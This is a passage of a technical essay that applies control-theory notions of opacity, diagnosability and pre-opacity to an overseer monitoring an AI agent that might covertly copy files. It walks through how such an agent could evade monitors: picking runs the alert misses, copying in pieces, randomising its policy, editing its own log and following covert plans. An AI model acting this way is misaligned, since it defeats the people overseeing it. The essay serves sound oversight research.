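A less reliable version of Log C makes a useful example. In this version, Log E, the storage monitor catches some copies and misses others. The honest part of the model is as before, with states 0, 1 and 2. After an unlogged copy and a move, the agent is in state 4, and one of two things happens:

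- the alert fires: 4 –*q*→ 5, then *d* forever in state 5
- the monitor misses the copy: 4 –*d*→ 6, then *d* forever in state 6

The construction starts from {0}, updates each estimate it has found for each possible log entry, and stops when no new estimates appear.

| Estimate | Next log entry | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| {0} | *r* | {1, 3} |
| {1, 3} | *m* | {2, 4} |
| {2, 4} | *q* | {5} |
| {2, 4} | *d* | {2, 6} |
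| {5} | *d* | {5} |
| {2, 6} | *d* | {2, 6} |

The secret states are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Log E is not opaque because one of its estimates, {5}, contains only a secret state. The only estimates in Log A are {0}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each includes a harmless state, so Log A is opaque.

### Why opacity is hard to verify

Log E produces only 5 of 127 possible estimates. The exponential growth that can occur in larger systems is probably unavoidable, because verifying opacity is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

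Bollig proves the hardness by reducing universality, a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete, to opacity. Universality is the problem of deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton N, which may have several possible moves for the same symbol, accepts every finite sequence of symbols. The reduction builds a system with two branches. On the private branch, the secret event happens unseen, and the system can then produce any sequence of symbols, followed by an end marker. On the public branch, there is no secret event, and the system can produce only sequences that N accepts, followed by the same marker. Every secret run has a cover exactly when N accepts every sequence, so a fast test for opacity would also give a fast test for universality.

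In this construction, the covert agent can leave any log, while the honest agent can leave only those allowed by a complicated rule. To prove that the covert agent is always safe from detection, one must show that the honest agent could have produced every log.

The twin-plant test avoids this difficulty for diagnosability because it only has to follow one pair of runs at a time. Opacity requires every covert run to have an honest run that produces the same log, and different covert runs may need different honest ones. Two covert runs can share their first hundred log entries and then diverge so that each needs a different honest run from the start. After reading those hundred entries, a verifier cannot yet rule out either honest run, so it has to keep track of every honest state that still fits the log. Saboori suggests that this difference may explain why polynomial-time tests exist for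 diagnosability but probably not for K-step opacity.

The memory requirement stays polynomial, because a program can explore the estimator one estimate at a time without storing all of it. Balun and Masopust show that two kinds of log entry are enough to make every kind of opacity in the table above PSPACE-complete. With only one kind of entry, the problems become easier. Initial-state opacity can then be tested in polynomial time, and the others are coNP-complete. Deciding opacity is harder when the system consists of several interacting modules. Masopust and Yin (2017) prove in *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* that the problem is then EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take exponential memory.

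### Neither opaque nor diagnosable

Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as "a strong version of lack of diagnosability". A system is opaque if every covert run stays hidden, but it fails to be diagnosable if even one does. Log E is neither opaque nor diagnosable. When the alert fires, the overseer knows about the copy. When the monitor misses the copy, the log is *r m d d …*, the estimate stays at {2, 6}, and the overseer never finds out.

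| Log | Covert runs that stay hidden however long the overseer waits | Opaque | Diagnosable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all | yes | no |
| E | some | no | no |
| B and C | none | no | yes |

In *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call secret runs strongly opaque if each one produces the same log as a non-secret run, weakly opaque if some do, and not opaque if none do. They note that a designer wants strong opacity against an adversary and non-opacity for a friendly user, such as a diagnoser.

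Applying their terms to an overseer requires deciding how soon after the copy a run counts as secret. Immediately after the copy in Log C, the log is *r*, just as it would be for an honest agent, so the run is hidden at that point even though the alert will expose it two events later. The solution is to count as secret only runs in which at least *n* events have followed the copy. A system is diagnosable exactly when, for some *n*, no such run shares its log with an honest run. This follows directly from the 1995 definition.

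Zheng and colleagues also give polynomial-time tests for weak opacity and non-opacity, which both come down to whether a confusing pair of runs exists.

An overseer needs more than the absence of opacity, which guarantees only that at least one covert run, possibly a very unusual one, would expose the agent. If the alert in Log E fires at random, the overseer will catch some fraction of the copying, and probabilistic versions of opacity measure such fractions. If the agent can influence the alert, for example by copying the files in small pieces, it can always choose a run that the monitor misses. Diagnosability rules this out because it requires every covert run to be detectable.

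The same gap exists for goals. Suppose an agent can choose not to copy. In Log B, its goal is not initial-state opaque, because only the covert agent can produce the log *r c*. However, a covert agent that never copies remains unidentified.

### When the overseer knows the agent's policy

A cover works only if the overseer believes that the agent might have performed it. Control engineers study this using supervisors, which disable some of a system's events. Yin explains that any non-secret run of the uncontrolled system can serve as a cover if the intruder does not know how the supervisor works; otherwise, the cover must be a run that the supervisor would permit.

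An AI agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, limits its possible runs much as a supervisor does. Treating the policy as a supervisor is an interpretation that the control papers do not propose. Suppose the overseer of Log A learns that the agent always copies the files when it can. The overseer can then rule out the run *r m*, and knows that the agent copied the files as soon as *m* appears in the log. Log A is still opaque to an overseer who thinks the agent may be honest.

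An agent can stay undetected even by an overseer who knows its policy, if that policy is to copy on some jobs and not on others, chosen unpredictably. Yin reports that nondeterministic supervisors can enforce opacity in some cases where deterministic ones cannot. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (2026) covers systems that are not opaque as a whole but can still keep the secret hidden under suitable control inputs. An agent that avoids the alert in Log E is an example, provided the overseer still thinks it could be honest.

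Cui and colleagues give an example of the intermediate case, where the intruder sees each control decision but does not know the policy. The intruder observes only one event, *a*, after which the system could be in any of seven states. It then sees three control decisions after *a*. The supervisor issues a decision whenever it observes an event, so at least three more events must have happened, which leaves only states 6 and 7. The system can enter state 6 only through an event that the supervisor had disabled at the time, so it must be in state 7, the secret state.

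The repair in the example changes one decision so that the supervisor no longer disables that event. The intruder's estimate is then {6, 7}, so the secret is safe again even though the system still goes to state 7. The looser supervisor hides more because it keeps an innocent alternative possible. For someone overseeing an AI agent, this is a second argument for tight permissions. Blocking an action prevents the harm it could do and, if the overseer knows about the block, also rules out innocent runs that the agent could have used as cover.

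Finding a policy that hides a secret from an intruder who knows the policy is hard, because the covers must be runs of the controlled system, and the policy being designed determines which runs that system has. In almost 20 years, nobody has found a general method for the case where the supervisor and the intruder each see events that the other misses. Earlier work solved the case where the intruder doesn't know the policy, and Cui and colleagues completely solve the intermediate case. Even without a method that works for every system, a particular agent may have a system that is easy to hide in, as Log A shows.

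### When the overseer can act, or the agent can edit the log

An overseer who can give the agent inputs may learn things that reading its log would never reveal. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems with Active Intruder* (Partovi, Jung and Lin, 2020) gives an example in which state 3 is secret. An intruder who sees only the outputs can never be certain that the system is in state 3. If the intruder can also choose the inputs, they can enter *x*₁ twice, which may leave the system in state 2 or state 3, and then enter *x*₂. If they then see the output *a*, they know the system is in state 3. If *a* is hidden from them, the same inputs do not separate the two states.

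A system is reactive current-state opaque if no sequence of inputs, together with the outputs it produces, can reveal a secret state. The corresponding properties for initial states and for whole runs are equivalent to this one.

For the tidying agent under Log A, a suitable input would be a request for the free disk space after the job. An extra copy leaves less space, so the answer distinguishes state 2 from state 4. The operating system has to supply the answer, because the agent could falsely report the figure an honest agent would give.

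Engineers who test finite-state machines use a similar tool, called a unique input/output sequence, to check whether a machine started in a particular state. Saboori explains that a machine that started in that state responds to the sequence of inputs differently from a machine that started in any other. The equivalent for goals would be a set of test tasks that an agent with the covert goal cannot complete in the way an honest agent would. No such set exists if the covert agent can imitate the honest one on every task.

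An overseer may also be able to inspect the system directly, but only a few times. *Synthesis of State-Attack Strategies for Anonymity and Opacity Violation* (2025) models this as a game in which an intruder decides after each new event whether to use one of a limited number of "state attacks", then combines the result with what the log already shows. For an overseer, these attacks would be a small number of spot checks. In Log A, one check of the storage after *m* is enough to establish whether there is a copy, but a check right after *r* may come before the agent has made one.

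The agent may also be able to alter the observations. Zheng and colleagues study attackers who change log entries before they reach the reader. In their example, the secret run *a f* and the harmless run *a b c* normally leave different logs, *a f* and *a c*. An attacker who replaces *c* with *f* makes the harmless run look like the secret one.

A reader who knows about the attack can no longer tell the two runs apart. A reader who does not know about it sees *a f* and is certain that the secret run happened, which is correct when it did. The uninformed reader seems to do better when measured on the secret run alone, but will draw the same conclusion from a harmless run whose log the attacker has changed. The definition for uninformed readers does not count this false accusation, because it compares the altered logs of secret runs with the unaltered logs of harmless ones. An overseer who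 suspects an agent can write to its own log should include the possible edits in the model, even though this makes the formal verdict worse.

### When the secret is what someone knows

Sometimes people need to hide the fact that they have learned something. *You Don't Know What I Know* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two investors who know each other's trading strategies. If one learns that the other now has enough information to buy a stock, the first can profit from the coming purchase without knowing the information itself.

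They call the corresponding property high-order opacity. It involves a user and an intruder with different observation maps, P_o and P_a, and a condition Know that is true of a log when the user knows the important fact. For every run *s* after which the user knows, there must be a run *t* after which the user does not know and which looks the same to the intruder:

(∀*s* ∈ L(G) with Know(P_o(*s*)) true) (∃*t* ∈ L(G) with Know(P_o(*t*)) false): P_a(*s*) = P_a(*t*)

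With an AI agent, the overseer can be the user and the agent the intruder, and the important fact is that the agent has made a copy. An overseer who wants to investigate before stepping in would prefer the agent not to know that the copy has been discovered. Suppose the agent sees all its own actions but not the alert *q*. In Log C, the alert always follows a copy and a move, so once the agent has reported *d* after making a copy, it can work out that the overseer knows. In Log E, the monitor is unreliable and misses some copies, but this also keeps the agent from knowing whether the overseer has found out, because it sees *r c m d* whether or not the alert fired.

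High-order opacity can hold even if the user never finds anything out. Log A satisfies it trivially, because the overseer never learns of the copy and so has no knowledge to conceal. An overseer would therefore have to require diagnosability as well, but the two conflict for the tidying agent. Log C is diagnosable, but the agent can work out from it when the overseer must know. With Log E, the agent cannot tell whether the overseer knows, but only because some alerts fail. An alert that always fires, but after a delay the agent cannot predict, would partly resolve the conflict. If the delay has an upper limit, the system is diagnosable, and the agent remains unsure whether the overseer knows until that limit has passed.

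Checking high-order opacity directly means building the user's estimator and then the intruder's estimator of the user's estimator, which can take doubly exponential time. Cui and colleagues avoid the second exponential by tracking only which pairs of states the user cannot tell apart, from the intruder's point of view. They use this method to show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, as is checking ordinary opacity.

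## Covert plans and pre-opacity

An overseer who wants to prevent an unauthorised copy has to predict it. In *Secure Your Intention*, Yang and Yin approach this problem from the perspective of the system being observed, treating its intention to reach a secret state as the information to be hidden. They call a system pre-opaque if an observer can never be certain, a set number of steps ahead, that it will reach such a state. Other kinds of opacity hide what a system is doing or has done.

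### A robot with two routes

Yang and Yin begin with a robot that moves between numbered locations and may attack location 9. An outsider sees the moves *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ but not *u*₁ or *u*₂. If the robot reveals its target too early, somebody can organise a defence.

- short route: 0 –*o*₁→ 3 –*o*₂→ 6 –*o*₃→ 9
- long route: 0 –*u*₂→ 2 –*o*₂→ 5 –*o*₁→ 8 –*o*₂→ 11 –*o*₃→ 9
- harmless route: 0 –*u*₁→ 1 –*o*₂→ 4 –*o*₁→ 7 –*o*₂→ 10

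On the short route, the outsider sees *o*₁ and knows the target two steps before the robot reaches it. On the long route, the log before the last move is *o*₂ *o*₁ *o*₂. The harmless route produces the same log and need not continue to location 9, so the outsider learns the target only when the robot arrives.

The long route is a covert plan, meaning that the part the outsider can see is also consistent with a permitted goal. It takes the robot two extra moves. The system still fails the test for pre-opacity two steps ahead, because the test covers every run and the short route reveals the target. This failure does little to help the defenders if the robot can choose the long route.

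### Knowing that it will happen and knowing when

There are two versions of the property, for two things an overseer might want to predict. K-step instant pre-opacity means that the overseer can never name a moment, K or more steps ahead, at which the system will be in a secret state:

(∀α ∈ P(L(G))) (∀*n* ≥ K): R*ₙ*(X̂(α)) ⊈ X_S

Here X_S is the set of secret states, and R*ₙ*(*q*) is the set of states the system can reach from the set *q* in exactly *n* events. The overseer's estimate X̂(α) is taken immediately after the latest log entry, before any further unlogged event.

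K-step trajectory pre-opacity means that the overseer can't tell, K steps ahead, that the agent will visit a secret state. For every log, at least one run consistent with it must be able to continue for K events and then stay out of the secret states indefinitely.

In both versions, K is the amount of warning the system must not give. If K is 2, the overseer may find out at most one step ahead.

Trajectory pre-opacity is stronger than instant pre-opacity. An overseer who can predict when a secret visit will happen also knows that one will happen, so a system that hides the visit must also hide its timing. The reverse does not hold, because a system can hide the timing of a visit that the overseer knows is coming. In one of Yang and Yin's examples, a system must take one of two routes and reaches a secret state after two events on one and after four on the other. The overseer can never predict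 the moment, so the system is instant pre-opaque for every K. But before any event occurs, the overseer knows that a secret visit is certain and at least two steps away, so the system is trajectory pre-opaque only for K ≥ 3. An overseer who can take away the agent's access needs to know only that a visit is coming, while one who can make only one brief inspection also needs to know when.

A secret can also consist of completing a sequence of events. Yang and Yin describe a person moving around a factory with a few door and motion sensors. The person has two secret tasks, going from the warehouse to workshop 1 and going from the warehouse to workshop 2 and then workshop 3. When a sensor shows the person entering workshop 2, the monitor can infer that the first task is already complete, which it failed to predict, and that the next move will complete the second. An AI agent's covert plan could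 also be a sequence of steps that are each permitted but forbidden in combination.

All of this assumes that the overseer reads each observation exactly. *Abstraction-Based Verification of Approximate Pre-Opacity for Control Systems* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) allows for imprecise measurements. In its example, a system that gives the readings 1.1 and 2.3 is one step from a secret state, and one that gives 1.2 and 2.1 is two steps away. An overseer who cannot distinguish readings that differ by 0.2 or less cannot tell whether the system will enter a secret state on its next step. An overseer who relies on file sizes or response times would face a similar problem.

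### Checking for pre-opacity

To check instant pre-opacity, an engineer builds the estimator and then works backwards from the secret states. The set ℑ₀ contains the secret states. ℑ₁ contains the states from which every next event leads into ℑ₀, ℑ₂ contains those from which every next event leads into ℑ₁, and so on. A system in ℑ*ₙ* will be in a secret state after exactly *n* events, whichever events occur. The system fails the test if one of the estimator's state estimates lies entirely inside some ℑ*ₙ* with *n* ≥ K.

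In Log D, where the agent has to request permission (*k*) before copying, the tidying agent has these runs:

- honest: 0 –*r*→ 1 –*m*→ 2, then *d* forever in state 2
- covert: 0 –*r*→ 1 –*k*→ 5 –*c*→ 3 –*m*→ 4, then *d* forever in state 4

Log B has no state 5, and *c* leads directly from state 1 to state 3. Only state 3, which the agent enters by copying and leaves at the next event, should count as secret. If state 4 counted too, an overseer who already knew about the copy could trivially predict that the copy would still exist a hundred steps later, and the system would fail for every K.

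| | Log B | Log D |
|---|---|---|
| ℑ₀, copying now | {3} | {3} |
| ℑ₁, certain to copy at the next event | empty | {5} |
| ℑ₂, certain to copy at the event after next | empty | empty |
| Estimates just after a log entry | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | {0}, {1}, {2}, {4}, {5} |

In Log D, the estimate {5} lies inside ℑ₁, so an overseer who reads *k* knows that the copy comes next. The overseer gets no earlier warning because ℑ₂ is empty. In Log B, the only estimate that lies inside any of the sets is {3}, and by then the agent has made the copy. Log B's ℑ₁ is empty because an agent in state 1 can still move the files instead.

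To check trajectory pre-opacity, the engineer deletes the secret states and looks for loops among the rest. An agent that can reach such a loop without passing through a secret state can avoid the secret states forever. The system passes if every estimate includes a state from which the agent could, K events later, be able to avoid the secret states forever.

Both tests can take exponential time because they use the estimator, and the instant test may also have to look exponentially far ahead. In Yang and Yin's example, a system runs in a loop of two, three or five states, and the overseer can't observe it and doesn't know which loop it is in. The overseer can still be sure that the system will be in a secret state at step 30, the first step at which all three loops would be in a secret state. Adding more loops makes that step exponentially later. If the log records every event, checking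 *n* = K is enough. Yang and Yin prove that both versions, like ordinary opacity, are PSPACE-hard to decide.

### Predictability

An overseer wants the opposite guarantee, that every bad event is foreseeable. Control engineers call this predictability or prognosability, and the standard definition comes from *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems* (Genc and Lafortune, 2009).

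Yin's tutorial explains predictability with two sets of states. A boundary state is a normal state in which the fault could be the next event. An indicator state is a normal state from which the fault will certainly happen within a finite number of steps. The system is predictable if, on every run that reaches a boundary state, the overseer knows by then that the fault is inevitable. The overseer can then raise an alarm before every fault, with no false alarms.

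*On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets a bound for each half of this guarantee. The overseer must predict every fault at least K steps ahead, and after an alarm the fault must follow within M steps. Log D meets this standard with K = M = 1. It can't with K = 2, because after *r* the agent might be two steps from a copy or might never make one.

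A predictable system is also diagnosable, since an overseer who knows that the copy is inevitable only has to wait until it must have happened. The reverse isn't always true. With log B, the system is diagnosable, since the log reveals the copy at once, but it is not predictable, since state 1 is a boundary state but not an indicator state. Better logging wouldn't change this, because even an overseer who saw every event would not know in state 1 whether the agent was about to copy the files or move them. Log D gives a warning only because the permission request changes the task itself.

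The result also depends on when the agent decides what to do. Suppose its goal is fixed from the start and an agent with the covert goal always copies. After reading, the covert agent is in a separate state 1′, from which the copy is inevitable. Log B still fails, but only because states 1 and 1′ look the same to the overseer. A more detailed log of how the agent reads the folder might let the overseer tell them apart. If the covert agent can refrain from copying, state 1′ is no longer an indicator state, and prediction is impossible again.

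Predictability takes much less computation to check than pre-opacity. The twin-plant test runs in polynomial time because it only has to check for two observation-equivalent runs, one ending in a boundary state and the other in a normal state from which the fault is not inevitable.

Predictability and trajectory pre-opacity are not exact opposites, as Yang and Yin point out. Predictability requires the overseer to foresee every fault, while trajectory pre-opacity requires the overseer to foresee no secret visit. The robot's system has neither property. The usual definition of predictability also treats a fault as permanent, whereas a system can enter and leave secret states repeatedly. An overseer who misses one secret act may still predict the next, as the factory monitor does.

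### Acting on a warning

| Log | When the overseer knows that the agent will copy | When the overseer knows that it has copied |
|---|---|---|
| A | never | never |
| B | not in advance | at once |
| C | not in advance | 2 events later |
| D | 1 event before | 1 event after |

The delay in the last row occurs because *c* is not logged. After *k*, the log is *r k* whether or not the agent has made the copy yet, and only *m* shows that it has. An overseer can therefore be sure that a secret act is coming without ever being sure that it is under way. Yang and Yin give an example of the same kind, in which the system is opaque about its current state but not about its next one.

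This makes it harder to step in. The overseer of Log D has to act between *k* and *c*, but the log doesn't show when that interval has ended. Yang and Yin count K in actual events, including unlogged ones, and assume that the overseer makes each prediction as soon as a new log entry appears. If the entry for *k* arrives one event late, the overseer gets no advance warning.

When logs are delayed, a system can pass Wang and colleagues' test for predictability even though a warning may not arrive before the failure. In the air-heating unit they studied, an abnormal dust reading means that the fan will fail two steps later. If reports can take up to two steps to arrive, the unit still passes, but the dust reading may arrive only as the fan fails.

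A warning measured in events can also be very short in real time, since a software agent might request permission and make the copy within milliseconds. *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (Cassez and Grastien, 2013) defines a version of predictability for models with clocks, which accounts for the minimum delay between the prediction and the event.

The overseer must also be able to act on the warning. Control engineers call a system safely controllable if they can diagnose a fault while they can still disable an event to prevent the forbidden outcome, as Moreira explains in a thesis. *Combining Online Diagnosis and Prognosis for Safe Controllability* extends this idea to warnings that come before the fault. In Log D, the overseer must be able to block *c*. If the overseer controls only the agent's network connection, the agent will still make the copy, although it may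 be unable to send the copy anywhere.

If the model lets the overseer refuse the request, state 5 has a second possible continuation and *k* no longer makes the copy inevitable. Log D then stops being predictable because the overseer could act on the prediction. Cui and colleagues face a related problem when they design supervisors, because whether a prediction holds depends on control decisions that nobody has made yet. For oversight, the simplest solution is to predict with a model of what will happen if nobody intervenes, so that "The agent will copy the files" means it will do so unless somebody stops it.

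An overseer may also refuse a request without being certain that a copy would follow, though this will cause some false alarms. *Stochastic Failure Prognosis of Discrete Event Systems* (Chen and Kumar, 2022) studies prediction in probabilistic models.

### Inevitable and wanted

Yang and Yin use the word "intention", but their definitions refer only to states and events. The overseer learns that the system can no longer avoid the secret state, which can be true even if the agent has no interest in reaching it. Suppose that requesting permission also triggers an automatic backup, and that the agent made the request only to open a protected file. After *k* a copy is inevitable, so under these definitions the agent's intention to copy has been revealed.

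It can also be false of an agent that does want the copy. Suppose a permission system turns down some requests at random. An agent that has just asked to copy the files, solely to have them, may still fail. Because the copy isn't inevitable, the agent has no revealed intention under the formalism, however obvious its aim may be.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not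 intend to destroy the car.

This gives sensible answers in both cases above. If a copy were guaranteed to exist, the agent that needed the protected file would still make its request, so the copy was a side effect. The agent that wanted only the copy would have no reason to make the request.

The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with some alternative policy π̂:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcomes in Y held as they would be under π]

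U is the agent's total utility and E is the expected value. If the inequality holds, the outcomes in Y are the reason for choosing π over π̂. Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may need more than one reason to act, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill. Y must also be minimal, with no outcome that could be left out, which excludes side effects such as the charity's newsletter. The full definition also limits the circumstances in which the outcomes are held fixed, to exclude results that would come about by luck.

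An agent's intended outcomes include the means to its goal. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee intends to acquire the beans, operate the machine and resist being switched off before it finishes, if it needs all three to succeed. Similarly, an agent that wants a copy under Log D also intends to obtain permission.

An agent's intent also depends on its beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis does not intend that death, because he does not know who the pedestrian is. Similarly, an agent that runs a command without knowing that the command copies files does not intend to copy them. Intent also does not depend on success, because the definition uses the agent's own model of the world.

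Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy it could follow. This is nearly the reverse of Yang and Yin's usage, in which an intention is revealed once the outcome is certain. How far the two conflict depends on why the outcome is certain. If an automatic backup will copy the files whatever the agent does next, the agent can no longer act with the intention of causing the copy, although an earlier action could have been intended to cause it. If the copy is certain only because the agent's own policy is to make it, the agent could still act differently, and the copy may well be intended. A discrete-event model can represent both cases with the same single arrow from state 5 to state 3.

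Ward and colleagues say explicitly that they are not defining intentions for the future, so the two accounts need not conflict. When an overseer is deciding whether to block the next event, the decision depends on inevitability, whatever the agent wants. The agent's reasons matter more when the overseer is deciding whether to let it work on other folders.

The overseer would have to do more than read the log to find out those reasons. Ward and colleagues test for intent by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this test to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it carried on to the end, so it had not intended to collect the coin. The overseer could test the tidying agent by copying the files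 in advance and seeing whether it still asked for permission to make a copy.

The behavioural test provably agrees with the definition based on reasons if the agent responds optimally to every such change and departs from its alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions at best approximately. In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the instructions were for or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling the tidying agent that a copy already exists could likewise change how it understands its job, as well as removing a reason to make another.

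## How much evidence noisy behaviour gives

Requiring certainty is too strict both for inferring a secret and for hiding one. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a system with two runs that leave the same log. One passes through the secret state and has probability 0.99, and the other avoids it and has probability 0.01. The system counts as opaque because the log could have come from the run that avoids the secret state, but an observer who guesses that the system passed through that state will be right 99% of the time. Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas (2013), in *Quantifying Opacity*, describe a program that fails the test for opacity even though it leaks its secret only through an error that appears in 1% of runs.

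An overseer of the tidying agent would face the first problem with Log A. If the agent copies the files on 99 jobs out of 100, the overseer can never prove from the log that it made a copy, but 99% confidence is more than enough to justify removing its access. To use that confidence, the overseer needs a model that gives the probability of each event in each state. These probabilities come from failure statistics for a pump or a valve, but for an AI agent they depend on its policy, so they are much harder to estimate accurately.

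### Almost certain diagnosis

Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005), in *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, weakened the 1995 definition of diagnosability in two stages. A-diagnosability still requires the overseer to be certain of the fault, but no longer requires this on every run:

(∀ε > 0) (∃N) (∀*s* ending in *f*) (∀*n* ≥ N): Pr(the overseer does not know of *f* after *n* more events | *s*) < ε

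Suppose a monitor scans the storage at every *d*, and each scan has an even chance of finding a copy. Every scan in a run could miss, so the system is not diagnosable in the 1995 sense. But the chance of ten misses in a row is under 0.1%, and it halves with each further scan, so the system is A-diagnosable. Log E is not A-diagnosable, because its monitor gets only one chance and any copy it misses stays hidden. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Bazille, Fabre and Genest, 2017) measures how diagnosable such in-between systems are, and studies how the detection delay is distributed when detection happens.

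In Masopust and Yin's simpler wording, a system is A-diagnosable if every run that contains a fault can continue in some way that reveals it. For a finite system, this depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. A scan that finds a copy one time in a million would therefore also pass this test, though the overseer would need about 4.6 million scans to have a 99% chance of finding the copy.

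AA-diagnosability also relaxes the certainty. The overseer only has to become more than α sure of the fault, for any α below 1:

(∀ε > 0) (∀α < 1) (∃N) (∀*s* ending in *f*) (∀*n* ≥ N): Pr(Pr(*f* | log) ≤ α after *n* more events | *s*) < ε

Haddad (2026), in *Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction*, gives an example that separates the two properties. A system starts out healthy or faulty with equal probability. At each step, a healthy system produces *a* with probability 3/4 and *b* with probability 1/4, and a faulty one does the reverse. Both can produce any sequence of *a*s and *b*s, so the overseer can never be certain which system it is. But each *b* triples the odds of a fault and each *a* divides them by three, so after four more *b*s than *a*s, the chance that the system is healthy is 1 in 82. In a faulty system, the number of *b*s minus the number of *a*s almost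 certainly grows without limit, which makes the system AA-diagnosable. Much of the evidence about an AI agent's goal is probably like this, in that an honest agent could have produced any single log entry.

Relaxing the requirement can make it easier or harder to check. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2014), in *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems*, found an error in an earlier polynomial-time test for exact diagnosability in probabilistic systems, and proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* (2016), by the same researchers, gives a polynomial-time test for AA-diagnosability if each faulty run may have its own N. If one N has to work for all faulty runs, as in the formula above, the problem is undecidable. This matters when an agent can behave well for any length of time before it misbehaves. A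 longer honest record makes a fault look less likely, so more evidence is needed afterwards to establish one, and there may be no single N that works for every faulty run. Most overseers would probably want to check diagnosability for a fixed tolerance, such as a 1% chance that an accusation is wrong, but that problem is also undecidable.

The log can also be noisy. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia wrote *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations* with nuclear facilities in mind, where sensors miss events or report the wrong ones. In their example, a sensor reports an event correctly 80% of the time, reports a different event 10% of the time and misses the event 10% of the time. They build a new automaton whose events are the sensor readings, and test it for the original properties.

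### Measuring how well a secret is hidden

Bérard and colleagues define two main scores for opacity. One, the "liberal" score, is the total probability of the logs from which an observer can infer the secret with certainty, so it is 0 exactly when the system is opaque. They compare two systems with the same three runs but different probabilities. Neither is opaque, but an observer can infer the secret with certainty a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other.

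The "restrictive" score is for systems that are already opaque, and reflects how doubtful the secret remains:

1 / score = Σ Pr(log) / Pr(no secret | log)

The sum runs over all possible logs. The score is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the logs that leave the least doubt. All complete runs look the same in Log A, so its score is the share of honest runs. It is 0.9 if the agent copies the files on 10% of jobs and 0.01 if it copies them on 99%.

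Yin describes a similar division in later work. Some researchers limit the overall probability that the secret is revealed, and can check this by combining the estimator with standard tools for probabilistic models. Others require the secret to stay improbable after every possible log. Whether a system meets that requirement is often undecidable, because the overseer's beliefs are now probabilities, with infinitely many combinations to search. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids an exhaustive search by looking for a mathematical certificate that guarantees a property with a given probability, even when the states are continuous.

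Lefaucheux's *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems* measures both diagnosis and opacity by the probability that a run is secret and its log discloses this. A diagnosable system discloses every secret run, except for a set with probability zero. For opacity, the designer chooses how much disclosure to tolerate. Lefaucheux's reason for the difference is that an undetected failure is usually serious, while a small chance of a leak may be acceptable. An overseer worried about a covert goal is in the same position as someone diagnosing failures, because missing the goal would usually be serious.

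A further measure comes from information theory. *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proposed measuring opacity by conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the secret that remains after someone has read the log:

H(Z | Y) = −Σ Pr(*z*, *y*) log₂ Pr(*z* | *y*)

The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) measures how much uncertainty remains about the secret Z after an observer sees the log Y. With two candidate goals, it is 1 bit if every log leaves them equally likely and 0 if every log identifies the goal. Shi and colleagues apply this measure to an observer who knows the agent's policy, and study how a planner can keep the uncertainty high while completing a task.

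The remaining uncertainty limits how well anyone can guess. Take a log that leaves the less likely goal with probability *e*. The best guess is the other goal, which is wrong with probability *e*, and the uncertainty is

h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

The function h is concave, so h of the average error is at least the average of h over all logs, which is H(Z | Y). If 0.5 bits remain, then h(*e*) ≥ 0.5, where *e* is the average error. Since h(0.11) is about 0.5, any guesser will be wrong at least about 11% of the time, however much computing power they have. This is the two-candidate case of Fano's inequality.

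Even the best guesser may be wrong more than 11% of the time. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely, and a spot check reveals the goal on half of all jobs and gives no information on the rest. The average uncertainty is again 0.5 bits, but the overseer has to guess at random on half of the jobs, and so is wrong on 25% of all jobs. That is the highest error rate the best guesser can have when the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits.

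Low entropy can also be misleading when covert agents are rare. If 1% of agents are covert, an overseer with an empty log has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty and can be right 99% of the time by calling every agent honest, but it would catch no covert agents. The overseer has to compare its uncertainty before and after reading the log to measure how much it learned from it.

### Evidence per step

Suppose some event, such as opening a file that the task doesn't need, occurs in 10% of an honest agent's steps and 12% of a covert agent's. (Researchers on goal recognition often derive such probabilities from the costs of different plans.) By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent is covert after reading the log are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

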